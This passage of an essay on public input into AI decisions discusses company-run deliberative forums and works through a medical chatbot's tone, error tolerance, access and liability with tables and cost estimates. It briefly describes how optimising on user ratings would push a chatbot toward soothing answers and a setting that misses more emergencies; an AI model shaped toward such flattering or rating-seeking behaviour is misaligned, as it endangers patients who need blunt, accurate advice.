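Organisers can influence the outcome too. They choose the questions, the experts and the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make these choices neutrally. An advisory committee reviewed the materials for Meta's forum. This review offers some protection against biased information, but less against a narrow agenda. Participants could say how humanlike a chatbot should be, but the proposals didn't include keeping chatbots out of Meta's apps altogether.

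Such exercises have become common in the industry. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines those commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* asks whether people should welcome this trend or worry about it, given that it began as governments were trying to regulate the same companies. OpenAI said its own efforts were meant to complement regulation, not replace it. A company could make that claim more credible by letting an outside body set the agenda and publishing a reply to every recommendation, including the ones it rejects.

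### A chatbot that gives medical advice

The dispute is easier to settle for particular decisions than for AI as a whole. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to answer medical questions has to decide how the chatbot should talk, which errors to tolerate and who may use it. Someone also has to decide who pays when its answers injure a patient.

| Decision | Whose views matter most | What else the decision needs |
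|---|---|---|
| Tone | Users, both immediately and some weeks later | Tests of whether users understood the advice |
| Error tolerance | Users and non-users who have seen the error rates | Doctors' checks of the chatbot's answers |
| Access | People who would gain or lose access, including non-users | A trial comparing people with and without the chatbot |
| Liability | The whole public, through its legislators | Records of injuries and estimates of costs |

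Users are the best judges of tone, since they read the answers, but the GPT-4o episode shows why the company shouldn't rely on their first reaction. A man with chest pain may prefer a soothing answer to one that tells him to call an ambulance. The company could randomly assign users a warm or a blunt style, then ask them a few weeks later what they understood, what they did and whether the answer helped. If the warm style did as well as the blunt one on all three, users' preference for it would be a good enough reason to choose it.

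Deciding which errors to tolerate requires facts that users don't have. Suppose that 10,000 people describe their symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. The company can choose between two settings:

| | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | People sent to hospital needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98 | 2 | 1,500 |
| Relaxed | 90 | 10 | 300 |

The cautious setting catches 8 more emergencies but leads to 1,200 more unnecessary hospital visits, or 150 for each extra emergency caught. Ratings would badly misrepresent this tradeoff. If half of the people sent to hospital needlessly gave a thumbs-down, the cautious setting would get 600 more complaints from them. The relaxed setting would get at most 8 more from people with missed emergencies, some of whom might be too ill to complain. Because a thumbs-down for a wasted afternoon counts as much as one for a missed heart attack,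 training on these ratings would push the chatbot towards the relaxed setting.

A general poll wouldn't help much either, because knowing that people are more concerned than excited about AI doesn't show how many unnecessary visits they would accept to catch one more emergency. Doctors can measure the two error rates, but how to trade one off against the other is a question of values. Non-users also have a stake in it, since they wait in the same emergency departments. The question suits deliberation because the facts fit on one page and most people have never had to think about them.

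Decisions about access have to consider people who don't have the chatbot yet. If the company offers it only to subscribers, their ratings can't show how much it would help someone who can't afford a doctor. A trial could give access to a random half of the volunteers and compare the health of everyone in the two halves six months later. Some non-users may not want the chatbot, and researchers could survey them to learn whether they object to it or simply have a doctor they like.

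The company might also let the chatbot act for patients, for example by ordering a repeat prescription. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on such AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same finding. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project, so they had an interest in learning which conditions would make agents acceptable. Still, the finding is more useful to the company than a general statement of worry about AI, because it could build an approval step into its chatbot and test it.

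Liability is the decision that the company's own users are least suited to make. Most of them will have had no serious problem, and the person harmed may be someone else, such as a child whose father followed the chatbot's advice. The company also has a stake in the outcome, so legislators and courts should decide.

Cost estimates would help the public advise AI companies. If one medical answer in a million caused an injury and the average compensation was $500,000, full liability would cost a company 50 cents per answer. A person who asked 20 medical questions a year would pay about $10 if the company passed on the whole cost. A pollster could ask both users and non-users whether that was a fair price for compensating the injured.

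Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law. The topics included healthcare and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI. The law concerns systems that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots, so the conclusions might not apply to a chatbot's medical advice. Even a perfect random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points for a percentage near 50, so Colorado legislators could probably learn more from the reasons people gave than from the number on each side.
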